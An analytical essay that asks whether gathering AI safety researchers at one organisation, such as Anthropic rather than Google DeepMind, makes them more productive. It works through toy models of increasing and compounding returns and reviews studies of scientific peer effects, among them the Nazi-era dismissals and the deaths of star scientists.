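# Does gathering AI safety researchers in one organisation make them more productive?

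## What does the claim say, and what would compounding returns mean?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because the systems act in ways nobody intended. Much of the technical work falls under alignment or control. The researcher Mark Xu describes alignment as getting AI systems to do what you want, and control as staying safe while still getting useful work out of them when alignment has failed. Other researchers measure what dangerous things a model can do, or try to explain its behaviour by studying its internal computations.

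Four kinds of employer hire AI safety researchers. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, have safety teams, whose main work is reducing the risks of the company's models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. Non-profits such as Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) work on safety without training frontier models. Governments run institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and its American counterpart. Universities have professors and doctoral students who study the subject. A researcher with a strong record can often choose among several of these employers, and nobody planned the distribution of talent that results from these choices.

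In October 2024, Xu argued in a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, that AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic compared with Google DeepMind. Xu does alignment research at the Alignment Research Center and worked for neither company at the time.

He started from the premise that DeepMind might well build the most capable models, because it had a lot of talent and owned many computers. Anyone worried about AI risk should therefore want a strong safety department there. Anthropic, by contrast, rented its computers. If a supplier such as Amazon started a rival effort and stopped renting out most of its machines, Anthropic would be in trouble, and so would the safety field if it had put most of its best people there.

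Xu suspected that Anthropic's stronger safety culture, which made it a more pleasant place for the average safety researcher to work, pulled people away from the distribution of researchers that would do the most good. Location had become a weaker reason to prefer Anthropic, because DeepMind had recently opened a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area and people who lived there could now join without moving. Xu had also heard that many researchers joined Anthropic without considering DeepMind, though he admitted that he had no first-hand evidence of this.

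Xu hedged the argument. He thought the choice between the two companies probably mattered less than the choice between working at any frontier company and working outside them all. After an AI disaster that fell short of extinction, the public might come to see company safety staff much as climate campaigners see people who work for oil firms. He also conceded that safety work at DeepMind involved more politics and bureaucracy and so might be less productive. That would matter most if safety researchers do good mainly through their research, which he called possible but not that plausible.

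Several people agreed with him. Neel Nanda, whom Xu had thanked for inspiring the post, replied that all the companies building advanced AI should have good safety teams (*All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*), and invited readers to join DeepMind's alignment team. A member of DeepMind's new Bay Area team did the same. Some of the people who agreed were therefore also recruiting colleagues, though that doesn't make Xu wrong. Others were less sure. A commenter named kave thought the point about culture depended on whether safety at a company is an O-ring process, which one weak part can ruin, or a Swiss-cheese process, in which each extra layer catches some failures.

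Another commenter offered three counterpoints in the reply most relevant to the productivity question. Centralisation might be good if there are compounding returns to having many very strong safety researchers in one place, because they would have good people to work with, learn from and get feedback from. Anthropic probably gave its safety teams more computing power per researcher than DeepMind did, although the commenter was not certain. A researcher who cared about influence might still do better at Anthropic, since DeepMind was much larger and more bureaucratic, and therefore harder to influence.

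Xu and this commenter differed greatly on what to count. The commenter thought research productivity probably outweighed the other considerations, while Xu doubted that research was the main way safety staff do good. Xu could therefore grant that gathering researchers makes them more productive and still tell them to go to DeepMind. A finding about productivity would settle the commenter's point but only part of Xu's.

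The commenter also makes the case for centralisation in a single sentence, arguing that gathering researchers is good *if* there are compounding returns. The commenter gives no evidence, which is reasonable in a forum comment, but someone still has to say what the returns would consist of and how to tell whether they exist.

Another argument in the thread for gathering researchers is about safety culture and is separate from the productivity claim. A commenter who had spent tens of hours trying to understand and influence the culture of Anthropic and DeepMind thought that Anthropic's safety culture was not yet good enough but was close enough for the right people to fix, and that DeepMind was too far gone. On that view, researchers should concentrate at Anthropic so that at least one company has a good enough safety culture, even though they might produce no more research there than anywhere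 else.

*Gathering*, or centralising, here means placing a large share of a field's strong researchers under one employer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines a different kind of centralisation, in which the West has a single project to build artificial general intelligence. Safety researchers could all work at one company while a dozen companies kept training models.

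### How colleagues help, and how close they have to be

In economics, a *peer effect* is a change in a researcher's output caused by the quality or number of people around them. At least three mechanisms could produce one in a safety team, and each changes differently as the team grows.

Learning from peers is the simplest channel. A researcher learns a way of setting up an experiment, or hears that a popular method fails under some condition, from someone at the next desk. The learner keeps the knowledge, and sharing it more widely takes little extra effort, since one talk can reach a hundred people about as easily as ten. This is probably the channel most likely to benefit from size alone.

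Feedback improves one piece of research at a time. A colleague who reads a draft might save the author three months by pointing out a duller explanation for the result, but a careful reading takes hours. Doubling the number of researchers doubles both the possible readers and the drafts, so each draft gets no more attention than before. A larger group does make it more likely that the author will find a well-matched reader, such as someone who tried the same thing last year. But each additional colleague should add less to this advantage, since the hundredth is rarely the best reader when the first fifty were already good.

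In mentorship, a senior researcher helps a junior one choose problems and supervises their work for months or years, until the junior can do independent research. The scarce input is again the senior researcher's time. An organisation with one mentor for every three juniors gives each junior the same number of hours whether it employs forty people or four hundred. Mentoring could improve if there were more mentors per junior or if the mentors were better, but neither follows from size alone.

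Two researchers can share a project, a building or an employer without sharing the other two. Co-authors can work at different companies, tenants of a shared office often have only the building in common, and large companies have staff in different cities who never meet. *Co-location* means working in the same building or city, whether or not for the same employer.

The distinction matters because the claim is about gathering researchers under one employer, while many of the supposed benefits seem to come from sharing a project or a building. Chance conversations over lunch require people to eat in the same place, and close criticism of an experiment requires someone who knows the experiment, usually a collaborator. A common employer also lets staff discuss confidential results, use the same internal models and code, and share computers. A manager can assign people to each other's projects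 without negotiating a contract.

Xu's own example shows that researchers can be near each other without sharing an employer. Once DeepMind had a safety team in the Bay Area, a researcher could work for DeepMind and live in the same region as Anthropic's staff. If most of the gain from strong colleagues comes from being near them, the field could split researchers more evenly between the companies and still keep much of that gain. This would not be possible if most of the gain comes from confidential results and internal tools.

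### Increasing returns

A group shows *increasing returns* when output per researcher rises as the group grows. It is a statement about size at one moment, and a small example makes it exact. Take a field of 100 equally able researchers. Someone working alone produces 1 unit of research a year, and each colleague in the same organisation raises that person's output by 0.01. In an organisation of *n* people, then, each produces

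1 + 0.01(*n* − 1).

If all 100 work in one organisation, each has 99 colleagues, so each produces 1.99 units and the field produces 199. If they are split into two organisations of 50, each produces 1.49 units and the total is 149. With four organisations of 25, the total is 124. These numbers are hypothetical and don't come from data. If the claim is true in this simplest form, a one per cent benefit from each colleague, too small for anyone to notice, would make one organisation a third more productive than two organisations of 50 combined.

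The size of the gap depends on the assumption that researchers at other organisations give no help at all. In practice, people read each other's papers, meet at conferences and share houses. If each researcher elsewhere adds half as much as a colleague, or 0.005, two organisations of 50 yield 174, which halves the loss from splitting the field. Anything that makes contact across employers easier narrows the gap further and weakens the case for gathering, even if colleagues help each other as much as assumed.

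Another weakness of the formula is that the ninety-ninth colleague helps as much as the first. That is hard to believe of feedback or mentorship, for the reasons just given, and only somewhat easier to believe of learning. Suppose instead that only the first 20 colleagues help. Everyone in an organisation of 25, 50 or 100 has at least 20 colleagues, so everyone produces 1.2 units and all three arrangements yield a total of 120 units. Strong colleagues still matter in this version, since each researcher produces a fifth more than they would alone, but gathering researchers into organisations larger than 25 adds nothing because they already have enough colleagues to get the full benefit.

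Colleagues also take up each other's time by holding meetings, asking for reviews and having to agree on priorities. If every colleague takes 0.002 units from a researcher's output and only the first 20 add anything to it, the earlier order reverses, with the single organisation yielding about 100 units, two organisations about 110 and four about 115.

| What colleagues do | One organisation of 100 | Two of 50 | Four of 25 |
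|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 0.01 | 199 | 149 | 124 |
| Each adds 0.01, and each researcher elsewhere adds 0.005 | 199 | 174 | about 162 |
| Only the first 20 add 0.01 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Only the first 20 add 0.01, and each colleague costs 0.002 | about 100 | about 110 | about 115 |

Coordination alone could not have reversed the order. If every colleague added 0.01 and coordination took away 0.002, each would still add 0.008 on balance, and one large organisation would still come out well ahead. The order reverses because colleagues beyond a certain number add no further benefit but still need coordinating. So the number to look for in studies of real scientists is how many colleagues a researcher can have before adding another stops helping. If that number is near 20, a company with a safety team of 30 already has nearly all the benefit of gathering researchers together, but if it is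 in the hundreds, the commenter may be right.

Increasing returns would also undermine the usual rule for allocating researchers. In another short post, on dividing researchers between alignment and control, Xu wrote that labour should shift until one more unit of research in either area lowers the probability of catastrophe by the same amount. This rule finds the best split as long as each additional researcher adds less than the previous one, but under the simple formula each adds more. With two organisations, a split of 50 and 50 satisfies the rule but produces a total of 149, the lowest of any split. A lopsided split, which would look like a mistake under diminishing returns, would be closer to the best arrangement. If the commenter is right about increasing returns, we can no longer presume that balance is good, at least for research output.

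### Compounding

Returns compound when earlier gains make later gains larger, as when interest left in an account earns more interest. In research, the clearest case is a junior researcher who learns the work and then becomes a mentor, so that each generation of mentors trains a larger one.

People often use "compounding returns" for both increasing returns and compounding, and the commenter's sentence doesn't distinguish them. Having good people to work with may only make everyone more productive this year. An organisation of 100 people could produce 199 units every year for ever with nobody training anybody, which would be increasing returns without compounding. Compounding can also happen without increasing returns. If every mentor in the field trained successors at the same steady pace, whatever the size of their employer, the field would grow exponentially, but two organisations of 50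 would grow as fast as one of 100, so there would be no case for gathering researchers in one place.

So an advocate of gathering has to show that good mentors produce more good mentors faster when they share a workplace or an employer, not just that they produce them. Suppose the number of mentors multiplies by 1.5 in each period in a gathered group, and by 1.4 when they are scattered across the field. If each group starts with ten mentors, the gathered group has 15 after one period and the scattered group has 14, a difference too small for any survey to detect. After five periods they have about 76 and 54, so the gathered group is roughly 1.4 times as large. After ten periods it is nearly twice as large.

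This is the most attractive form of the argument, since a slight advantage in training eventually outweighs almost any fixed advantage from scattering the researchers. If scattering them made the field 20 per cent more valuable from the outset, say because different groups tried different ideas, the gathered group would still overtake the scattered ones during the third period because it grows faster.

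But a large lead could take many years to build. A period in this example is the time it takes to turn a beginner into someone who can train beginners. If that takes two years, five periods are a decade. Someone who expects the important decisions about AI within three or four years should count on one or two periods, over which the gathered group gets 7 to 15 per cent ahead. Slow compounding is therefore worth less if AI progress is fast, which is also a . reason to consider safety research urgent.

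This kind of growth is also limited, because each new mentor needs juniors to teach, money to pay them and posts for them to fill. If the supply of able beginners is fixed, the gathered group can keep multiplying by 1.5 only by taking beginners whom others would have trained, and the field as a whole may grow no faster than before. Mentors also leave. Another participant in the thread, arguing that working at an AI company does not ruin a career, gave examples of people who had moved to other organisations. Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center and then to the US AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK institute, and Beth Barnes founded METR after working at DeepMind and OpenAI.

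Although the commenter did not intend this point, those careers suggest that an organisation that trains researchers well may benefit the whole field while keeping little of the growth for itself, because researchers who leave take their skills with them. A field could therefore benefit from a strong training ground without keeping its researchers together afterwards. Three well-known examples cannot show how common this is, especially since observers remember the people who became heads of institutes.

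### Why a productive cluster proves little

If the organisation with the most strong safety researchers also produced the most good research per person, that would not confirm that gathering researchers makes them more productive, because at least three other things produce the same pattern.

*Sorting* is the most familiar. Strong researchers like to work with other strong researchers, and employers with many applicants can pick the best. Suppose now that 50 of the 100 researchers each produce 2 units a year and the other 50 each produce 1, regardless of where or with whom they work, so there is no peer effect. If the stronger 50 all join one company, its staff will produce twice as much per person as everyone else, but the field will still produce 150 units a year, as it would under any other arrangement.

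Xu described Anthropic as having a pleasant culture, a good name among safety researchers, and applicants who, he had heard, do not look elsewhere. These conditions favour sorting because they let a company be selective. Anthropic's researchers might be excellent because they were already excellent when it hired them.

Comparing each researcher's output before and after a job change helps, but it does not fully solve the problem. Companies tend to hire people whose work has just begun to attract attention, and these researchers would probably have produced more the next year in their old jobs too.

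The effects of shared resources can also be mistaken for peer effects. Safety experiments on large models need computing power, access to the models and engineers who keep the systems running. A researcher who moves to a company with more of these resources may produce more because of them. The commenter who raised compounding returns separately guessed that Anthropic had more computing power per safety researcher. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a comparison of the companies' research output, reports second-hand that safety researchers at DeepMind whom its author knows tend to describe more difficulty in getting resources. This evidence is weak, but it suggests that a comparison between Anthropic and DeepMind would have to account for resources before crediting colleagues.

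The practical advice would also differ. Researchers should move to where the colleagues are if colleagues make them more productive, but if computing power does, DeepMind could match the result by giving its safety staff more of the computers it already owns, without anyone changing jobs. In that case, gathering researchers could even make them less productive, because a company that sets aside a fixed amount of computing power for safety has less for each researcher every time it hires one.

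The last source of confusion is the difference between one organisation's gains and the field's gains. Suppose, as in the simple formula, that each colleague adds 0.01 to a researcher's output, and that one researcher moves from an organisation of 30 to an organisation of 70. The larger organisation's output rises by 2.4 units, because the newcomer produces 1.7 and each of the 70 existing staff produces 0.01 more. Its managers will correctly conclude that strong hires add more than their own output. But the smaller organisation loses 1.58 units, of which 1.29 is the researcher's own output and 0.29 is the help they gave 29 colleagues. The field therefore gains 0.82 units, and about two-thirds of the larger organisation's gain is a transfer from the smaller one.

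That version is the most favourable to gathering. If only the first 20 colleagues help, the larger organisation gains 1.2 units, the smaller one loses 1.2, and the field gains nothing, although everything looks just as good from inside the company that did the hiring. Testimony from the staff of a successful group is therefore limited evidence of a gain to the field, because they see who arrived but seldom see what happened to the place that person left.

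Whether a company's private gain also benefits the public depends partly on what its researchers publish. One participant in the thread argued that alignment research has value wherever people do it, and that if the results come out, nobody should hold their origin against them too much. That is reasonable, but researchers who publish everything help people at other companies about as much as they help many of their own colleagues, which weakens the reason for gathering. If they keep their results inside the company, their colleagues may gain a large advantage that the rest of the field never shares.

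Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the worry about secrecy further. He objects to a world in which the best scientists can reach the frontier of AI only by joining a handful of secretive companies, so that taking part depends on the permission of a few individuals. He sees safety as a matter of correcting errors, and he wants more of the best researchers working on the risks. His objection applies to gathering researchers at Anthropic, but it applies almost as strongly to Xu's remedy, because researchers who move from one frontier company to another still work in secret. An argument about the good of the whole field has to include non-profits, institutes and universities, a comparison Xu himself thought was more important.

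### What would count as evidence

The most useful studies use a *natural experiment*, an outside event that changes who works with whom for reasons unrelated to how productive they are. Examples include a colleague's unexpected death or a government forcing people out of their posts. Since nobody chose the new arrangement, sorting cannot explain what follows. If peer effects are real, researchers should produce more after gaining strong colleagues and less after losing them.

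Few people doubt that colleagues make researchers more productive, but the case for gathering them in one organisation also requires that the benefit keep rising at the sizes in question. A study that compares isolated scientists with members of a good department is weak evidence on whether a safety team of 200 is more productive than two teams of 100. The benefit also has to depend on having the same employer. If researchers who share a building but work for different organisations help one another about as much as co-workers do, a shared office would provide the benefit and leave them free to work for whichever company needs them. The test for compounding returns is whether juniors who train in a large concentration of talent go on to train others sooner, or in greater numbers, than equally promising juniors elsewhere.

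Several findings would count against the claim. The advantage of large groups might disappear once researchers account for whom the groups hired and what equipment they had. Adding colleagues might stop helping beyond a couple of dozen, as in the capped example. The organisations that people leave might lose as much output as the organisations they join gain, so gathering them would leave total output unchanged.

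Output per person could also rise while its value falls. Researchers who talk every day may come to favour the same few approaches, and counts of papers and citations don't adjust for overlap between results. In the example most favourable to gathering, one organisation yields 199 units and two yield 149. If a quarter of the work in the single organisation repeated what a colleague had already done, it would yield only about 149 units of distinct work, the same as the two smaller organisations if they avoided such repetition.

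## Do strong scientists make their colleagues more productive?

On 7 April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the German civil service, to which most university professors belonged. The law counted anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent as Jewish. Within two years the universities had lost about 13 per cent of their chemists, 14 per cent of their physicists and 18 per cent of their mathematicians. The losses were uneven. Göttingen lost about 40 per cent of its physicists and almost 60 per cent of its mathematicians, but no chemists. This created a natural experiment among the scientists who stayed, because some lost many of their best colleagues while others in the same subject lost none, and nobody had chosen a department with the expulsions in mind.

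Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, used the Nazi government's dismissals of scientists to test whether the quality and number of colleagues affect a scientist's output. He followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no effect on the output of those who stayed when they lost department colleagues, even outstanding ones.

In his 2009 working paper of the same title, Waldinger counted each person's papers in leading journals and, as a second measure, the citations those papers received over the next fifty years. He then compared the change in output after 1933 in departments that had lost people with the change in departments that had not. This comparison removes fixed differences between people and between departments, so it doesn't matter that the dismissals hit the better departments hardest.

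The dismissed physicists were 14 per cent of the total but had produced 39 per cent of the citation-weighted output. Yet those who stayed published about as much as physicists whose departments had lost nobody. Waldinger also found no effect when he looked separately at younger and older scientists, at people with the same specialism, or at the loss of top colleagues alone. For the loss of a Nobel laureate from an average department, his main estimates rule out a fall of more than 0.0017 papers a year for each remaining physicist, who published about half a paper a year in these journals. For chemists, who averaged 1.7 papers, they rule out a fall of more than 0.05. The mathematics estimate is much less precise and can't rule out a loss of about a sixth.

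Waldinger's result on the *number* of colleagues, which is what matters for increasing returns, is weaker. He estimates that each additional colleague raised a chemist's output by 0.018 papers a year, about 1 per cent of the average, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 2 per cent. This is not statistically significant, but 1 per cent per colleague is also the figure that made one organisation of 100 a third more productive than two of 50 in the simple formula for increasing returns. The departments were also small. An average physics department had 13 members, and the largest department in the sample, chemistry in Berlin, had 45. Waldinger therefore gives good evidence that a brilliant colleague did not raise the output of everyone else in a department, but very little evidence on whether output per person rises with headcount.

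Another weakness of the comparison is that it assumes losses in some departments did not harm the others. If the loss of Einstein hurt physicists all over Germany equally, the harm would not show up in the comparison, because both groups would have suffered it. Waldinger addressed several more obvious concerns. For instance, stayers might have inherited laboratories, but mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who rarely need one, showed the same pattern. He also did not find that stayers in the affected departments won more promotions or grants. His method isolates the effect of colleagues from that of laboratories, seminars and students, so he stresses that some universities were still better places to work than others.

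Other evidence on department colleagues is more favourable. In *Peer Effects in Academic Research*, Bosquet, Combes, Henry and Mayer (2022) studied economists under a system that assigned new colleagues to departments more or less at random. They found that colleagues helped each other beyond any papers they wrote together. The help came from people in the same narrow field, and mostly from senior researchers to junior ones. This result and Waldinger's may both be right, because his sample had few juniors. He counted only people with the right to teach at a university, which excluded assistants and doctoral students.

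### Losing a co-author

The dismissals also broke up research partnerships, most of them between people at different universities. Nearly all the dismissed scientists emigrated immediately, and their joint work with those who stayed mostly ended. In the working paper, Waldinger compared remaining scientists who had lost a recent co-author with those who had not. Losing a co-author of average quality cut an average physicist's output by about 13 per cent and an average chemist's by about 16.5 per cent, and losing a better one reduced output further.

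Some of that fall is unsurprising, since the pair could no longer write papers together. So he repeated the test on papers written without the lost partner. These fell too, even though the stayer had more time for them, which suggests that the partner had been helping with the stayer's other work. Losing a co-author from the 1920s with whom the stayer had already stopped publishing made no difference.

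These figures are less certain than the result on departments. Chemists who lost a co-author seem to have been publishing slightly less even before 1933, and the co-author analysis leaves out mathematics because only one mathematician in the sample lost a co-author. Physicists who lost a prolific co-author recovered after some years. The abstract of the published article reports only the department result, so the 13 and 16.5 per cent figures are best credited to the working paper.

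A study of sudden deaths supports the same conclusion. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008), a working paper later published in a journal in 2010, began with 10,349 elite American life scientists, chosen for distinctions such as heavy funding, heavy citation or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Of these, 112 had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They had an average of 47 co-authors each on the staff of American medical schools. The economists matched each of these co-authors with a scientist of similar career age and record who had worked with an elite scientist who did not die.

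After a star scientist died, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and stayed down. Losing the star's influence with grant committees and the like does not seem to explain the fall, because co-authors of stars who were well connected to the main American funder of medical research saw no larger a drop than others. Output fell most among those who worked on topics close to the star's, and Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the star had been an irreplaceable source of ideas.

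Spread evenly over 47 co-authors, a loss of 5 to 8 per cent equals the yearly output of between two and four average collaborators, on top of the star's own work. Valuing a strong researcher only by the papers with that person's name on them therefore leaves out a good deal. This supports half of the case for gathering researchers. The other half is that the benefit should depend on being in the same place, and the same study is discouraging on that point, because Waldinger notes that co-authors at the star's own location lost no more than co-authors elsewhere.

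The main weakness for this question is that Azoulay and his colleagues observed only co-authors, so they missed anyone who worked nearby and talked to the star every day but never wrote a paper with them. Death also ends all contact, whereas a researcher who moves from Anthropic to Google DeepMind can still answer former colleagues' emails, at least about work that both companies allow their staff to discuss.

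### Helpful people and productive people

Strong researchers differ in how much they help their colleagues. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, measured helpfulness separately from productivity by using the acknowledgements in immunology papers, where scientists thank people who commented on a draft or supplied materials. He called scientists "all-stars" if they were both highly productive and highly helpful, "lone wolves" if they were highly productive but of average helpfulness, and "mavens" if they were highly helpful but of average productivity. He then followed the co-authors of 149 scientists who died, counting only the papers they wrote without the dead scientist.

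Oettl's comparison group was the co-authors of scientists who died and were ordinary on both counts. Relative to this group, the quality of output fell by 16 per cent for co-authors of all-stars and by 14 per cent for co-authors of mavens, with no distinguishable change for co-authors of lone wolves. He measured quality by citations and the standing of the journals. The number of papers did not fall in any group. Quality fell more after the deaths of scientists who had given criticism and advice than after the deaths of those who had given technical help or materials.

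Acknowledgements are a rough measure of helpfulness. Authors thank famous people for politeness or protection, and some of the most useful advice is given informally and never acknowledged. The study also can't show that a helpful scientist improves the work of a whole department, because all the survivors were co-authors. Still, the gap between mavens and lone wolves is hard to explain by politeness alone, and it matters for hiring. A company that gathers the researchers with the best publication records could end up with mostly lone wolves, who would be productive but wouldn't make each other more productive.

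### Colleagues as competitors

In the studies above, colleagues either helped or made no difference. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Which Peers Matter?*, found a setting in which losing colleagues was an advantage. After the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of its 12,224 active mathematicians emigrated. In the decade before, the emigrants had published on average about twice as many papers as those who stayed. Borjas and Doran tracked the publications of the mathematicians who remained, using data from 1982 to 2008. For each one, they separately measured the loss of people who worked on the same topics, people in the same institution, and former co-authors.

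Emigration was not random, so the study needed a predictor of who would leave that was unrelated to the later careers of those who stayed, and it used Jewish surnames. Mathematicians with such names were more than twice as likely to emigrate, partly because of Soviet anti-Semitism and partly because Israel welcomed them. A mathematician working among many Jewish colleagues in 1980 could not have foreseen that they would leave in the 1990s.

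When 10 per cent of the people working on a mathematician's topics emigrated, the mathematician published about 8 per cent more. Losing department colleagues had no consistent effect, and neither did losing an average co-author. But among the 5 per cent of mathematicians with the best collaborators, output fell by 8 per cent for every 10 per cent of their collaborators who emigrated.

Borjas and Doran attribute the gain to reduced competition, because the emigrants left behind jobs, research money, students and pages in Soviet journals. Journal space cannot fully explain the gain, since the stayers also published more in about forty top international journals, which the exodus hardly affected. Surnames are an imperfect guide to who was Jewish, and the Soviet collapse changed so much else that the result rests heavily on comparing stayers with one another. Mathematics in a collapsing country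 is also an extreme case of competition for a fixed supply of posts. But colleagues compete elsewhere too, so Waldinger's null result may mean that department colleagues help and hinder each other by about the same amount.

### Moving to a better department

If strong colleagues raised everyone's output, researchers who moved to stronger departments should become more productive. Kim, Morse and Zingales studied this in economics and finance faculties, and their work is often read as showing that elite departments once had an advantage that later faded. Waldinger summarises their 2006 draft, *Are Elite Universities Losing Their Competitive Edge?*, as finding that the effect of colleagues was positive in the 1970s and 1980s and negative in the 1990s, possibly because communication became easier. This is plausible, since an economist who can email anyone has less need of the person next door.

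Waldinger objects that the draft did not deal with sorting, so the early advantage may reflect whom the elite departments hired. He also found no effect of local colleagues in the 1920s and 1930s, when scientists at different universities relied on letters, trains and conferences. If local colleagues did not matter then, email can hardly be the reason they do not matter now. I think this second objection is weaker than it seems, because German physicists in 1930 and American economists in 1975 might have worked differently.

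*Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (Yan and Ni, 2026), a newer and much larger study, tracked 11,535 American academics who changed university between 2011 and 2020 and more than 200,000 who stayed put. More of the moves were to a more prestigious university than to a less prestigious one. The study matched movers with similar people who had stayed in the mover's old department, and found differences close to zero in papers, citations and top-cited work. The share of movers' co-authors who were new did rise, by about two percentage points.

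This was not a natural experiment, because the academics chose to move. In one comparison with people who stayed, movers published 1.2 to 1.8 more papers a year afterwards, which Yan and Ni attribute to the movers' output already rising. Their explanation assumes the rise would have continued without the move. Full professors are a partial exception to the null result. They published slightly fewer papers after a move, but their citation impact was 25 to 35 per cent higher five years later. Even so, a move to a better university usually brings better facilities as well as better colleagues, and if the two together barely change the average mover's output, colleagues alone are unlikely to have much effect.

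### Why co-authors matter more than neighbours

Most colleagues at the German universities Waldinger studied did not write papers together. Only about 4 per cent of physics papers and 5 per cent of chemistry papers had a co-author on the teaching staff of the same university. Suppose that losing a co-author reduces a scientist's output by 13 per cent and losing any other colleague has no effect. If one colleague in twenty is a co-author, the average departure reduces output by 0.65 per cent, which would be very hard to detect. If one in three is a co-author, the reduction is more than 4 per cent. A study of departments could therefore find no effect and a study of co-authors a large one without contradicting each other.

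Close criticism also tends to come from collaborators, and scientists could replace a neighbour's general conversation more easily than a collaborator's detailed knowledge of the project. Waldinger points out that German science was closely connected. His example is Niels Bohr's two weeks of lectures in Göttingen in 1922, which drew physicists from Munich, Frankfurt, Copenhagen and Leiden.

If the benefit comes from collaboration, a larger organisation helps only by giving people more or better collaborators. A researcher has time for perhaps half a dozen close collaborators, whether the employer has 30 staff or 300, so the benefit should level off, much as in the example where only the first 20 colleagues helped.

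### How far this carries over to AI safety

None of these studies includes AI researchers. Much safety research is experimental work by teams, so a larger share of a safety researcher's colleagues are collaborators than in a German physics department. That makes the co-author results a better guide than the null result for neighbours, which strengthens the case for gathering researchers in one organisation. The case is weaker once a safety team has grown into a dozen separate projects, because a new project adds neighbours rather than collaborators for the people already there.

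Confidentiality matters more. A German physicist could write to anyone about an unfinished idea, and an American professor who changes university can keep old co-authors, but someone who leaves a frontier AI company usually cannot go on working with former colleagues on its unreleased models. Researchers therefore need a common employer to collaborate on such work at all, a situation none of the academic studies could test. But confidentiality also makes gathering researchers more disruptive, because someone recruited from another company has to end one set of partnerships to form another. The studies of deaths and dismissals measured the loss from ending partnerships, but not how quickly new ones make up for it.

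The field is also young, with many beginners and few experienced people outside the main organisations, so a junior researcher who loses a good adviser may struggle to find another. Waldinger's null result for established professors is little evidence about junior researchers. Borjas and Doran report that, in separate work, he found that doctoral students did suffer when their supervisors left.

Computing power pulls in the other direction. Borjas and Doran count it among the resources that researchers share, and their model shows what happens when a group grows and its resources do not. Let φ be the percentage by which research output rises when the stock of ideas grows by 1 per cent, and let *s* be the share of output that comes from resources such as posts and computers. In the simplest version, if the number of researchers grows by *m* per cent, the contribution of one more researcher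 changes by

(φ − *s*) × *m* per cent

while resources stay fixed, and by φ × *m* per cent once resources have grown in step. Take φ as 0.1 and *s* as 0.3, figures chosen only for illustration. Ten per cent more researchers then lower the contribution of the next one by 2 per cent if they must share the same computers, and raise it by 1 per cent if the computers grow with them. Experiments on large models probably depend on equipment far more than mathematics does, so *s* should be higher and the penalty for crowding larger.

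## How much do junior researchers gain from strong senior ones?

German professors kept publishing at their usual rate after the Nazi dismissals removed brilliant colleagues from their departments, but their doctoral students had more to lose. Waldinger argues that the local department matters much more to young researchers because they do not yet belong to a professional network outside their university. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used the same dismissals to measure how much the department matters to them.

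He studied all 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. A typical student took courses for four or five years and then spent about three on a dissertation. The students had all finished their careers by the time he studied them, so he could see who had published their dissertation in a leading journal, who had become a full professor, and how often other mathematicians had cited each person's work.

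Waldinger measured a department's quality by the average score of its professors. To calculate each score, he added up the citations that the professor's papers in leading journals from 1925 to 1932 received over the next fifty years, then divided by eight, the number of publication years covered. A professor with two such papers, cited ten and six times, scored 2. Each professor's score was fixed, so a department's quality changed only when somebody joined or left.

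Good departments normally attract good students, which makes their teaching look better than it is. A quarter of the students at the ten best departments became full professors, against 12 per cent of students elsewhere, but those figures don't show how much the departments contributed. When the Nazis dismissed 41 mathematicians in 1933 and 1934, departments changed for reasons that had nothing to do with their students. Those dismissed had, on average, four times the citation score of those who stayed, so quality collapsed in places like Göttingen. Some other departments lost their weaker professors. The technical university in Aachen lost three of its seven mathematicians, and its average quality rose. These differences let Waldinger separate the effect of losing good teachers from the effect of losing teachers in general.

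He estimated what happened to students when their department's quality rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely departments differ.

| Outcome | All students | Gain from one standard deviation of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
| Had work that others ever cited | 30% | 16 percentage points |
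| Lifetime citations | 11 | 6.3 |

Each gain is slightly more than half the average in the middle column. This is a very large effect, and it lasted a whole career.

The effect may not be due entirely to the quality of the supervisors. Waldinger got the same results when he left out Jewish students, whom the Nazi government also persecuted and who might have clustered in the departments that lost most. But German students changed university once on average during their studies, so some of the best may have left damaged departments after 1933. Losing a supervisor halfway through a dissertation is also disruptive in itself. Disruption can't easily explain the whole effect, because students in Aachen lost teachers too. But losing a famous supervisor may be more disruptive than losing an obscure one, and according to a report on the study in Times Higher Education, students of highly cited professors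 suffered most.

The 10-point gain overstates what the whole field gained. Germany had a limited number of chairs in mathematics, 117 at the start of 1933, so part of the gain must have come at the expense of students from other departments. Space in the top journals is also limited, though less strictly. Citations are a better guide to whether the students did more valuable mathematics, and those rose as well.

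### Should strong teachers work together?

Drawing on his results, Waldinger told Times Higher Education that the best way to foster excellent research is to set up large doctoral programmes in a small number of high-quality universities, as Germany had before the war. This is close to the argument for gathering AI safety researchers in one organisation. His other study found that professors gain from strong co-authors but not from strong departments.

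His estimates support only part of it. If ten students move to a department one standard deviation better than their own, we should expect 1.3 more of them to publish in a top journal. But if two departments that far apart, with twenty students each, swap professors until they are equally good, one group of students gains half a standard deviation and the other loses as much, so the total number we expect to publish stays the same. The estimates suggest that it helps to put students where the strong professors are, but they give no reason to think that strong professors teach better when they work alongside each other.

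Putting more students with each strong professor is worthwhile only if the professors can handle them. Waldinger's evidence on this is encouraging, since he ruled out the possibility that students suffered merely because the remaining professors had more of them to teach. But German mathematics students spent more years on courses than on their dissertations, and a lecturer can take on extra students more easily than an AI safety mentor who reads code and experimental results each week.

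### Good teaching or good students?

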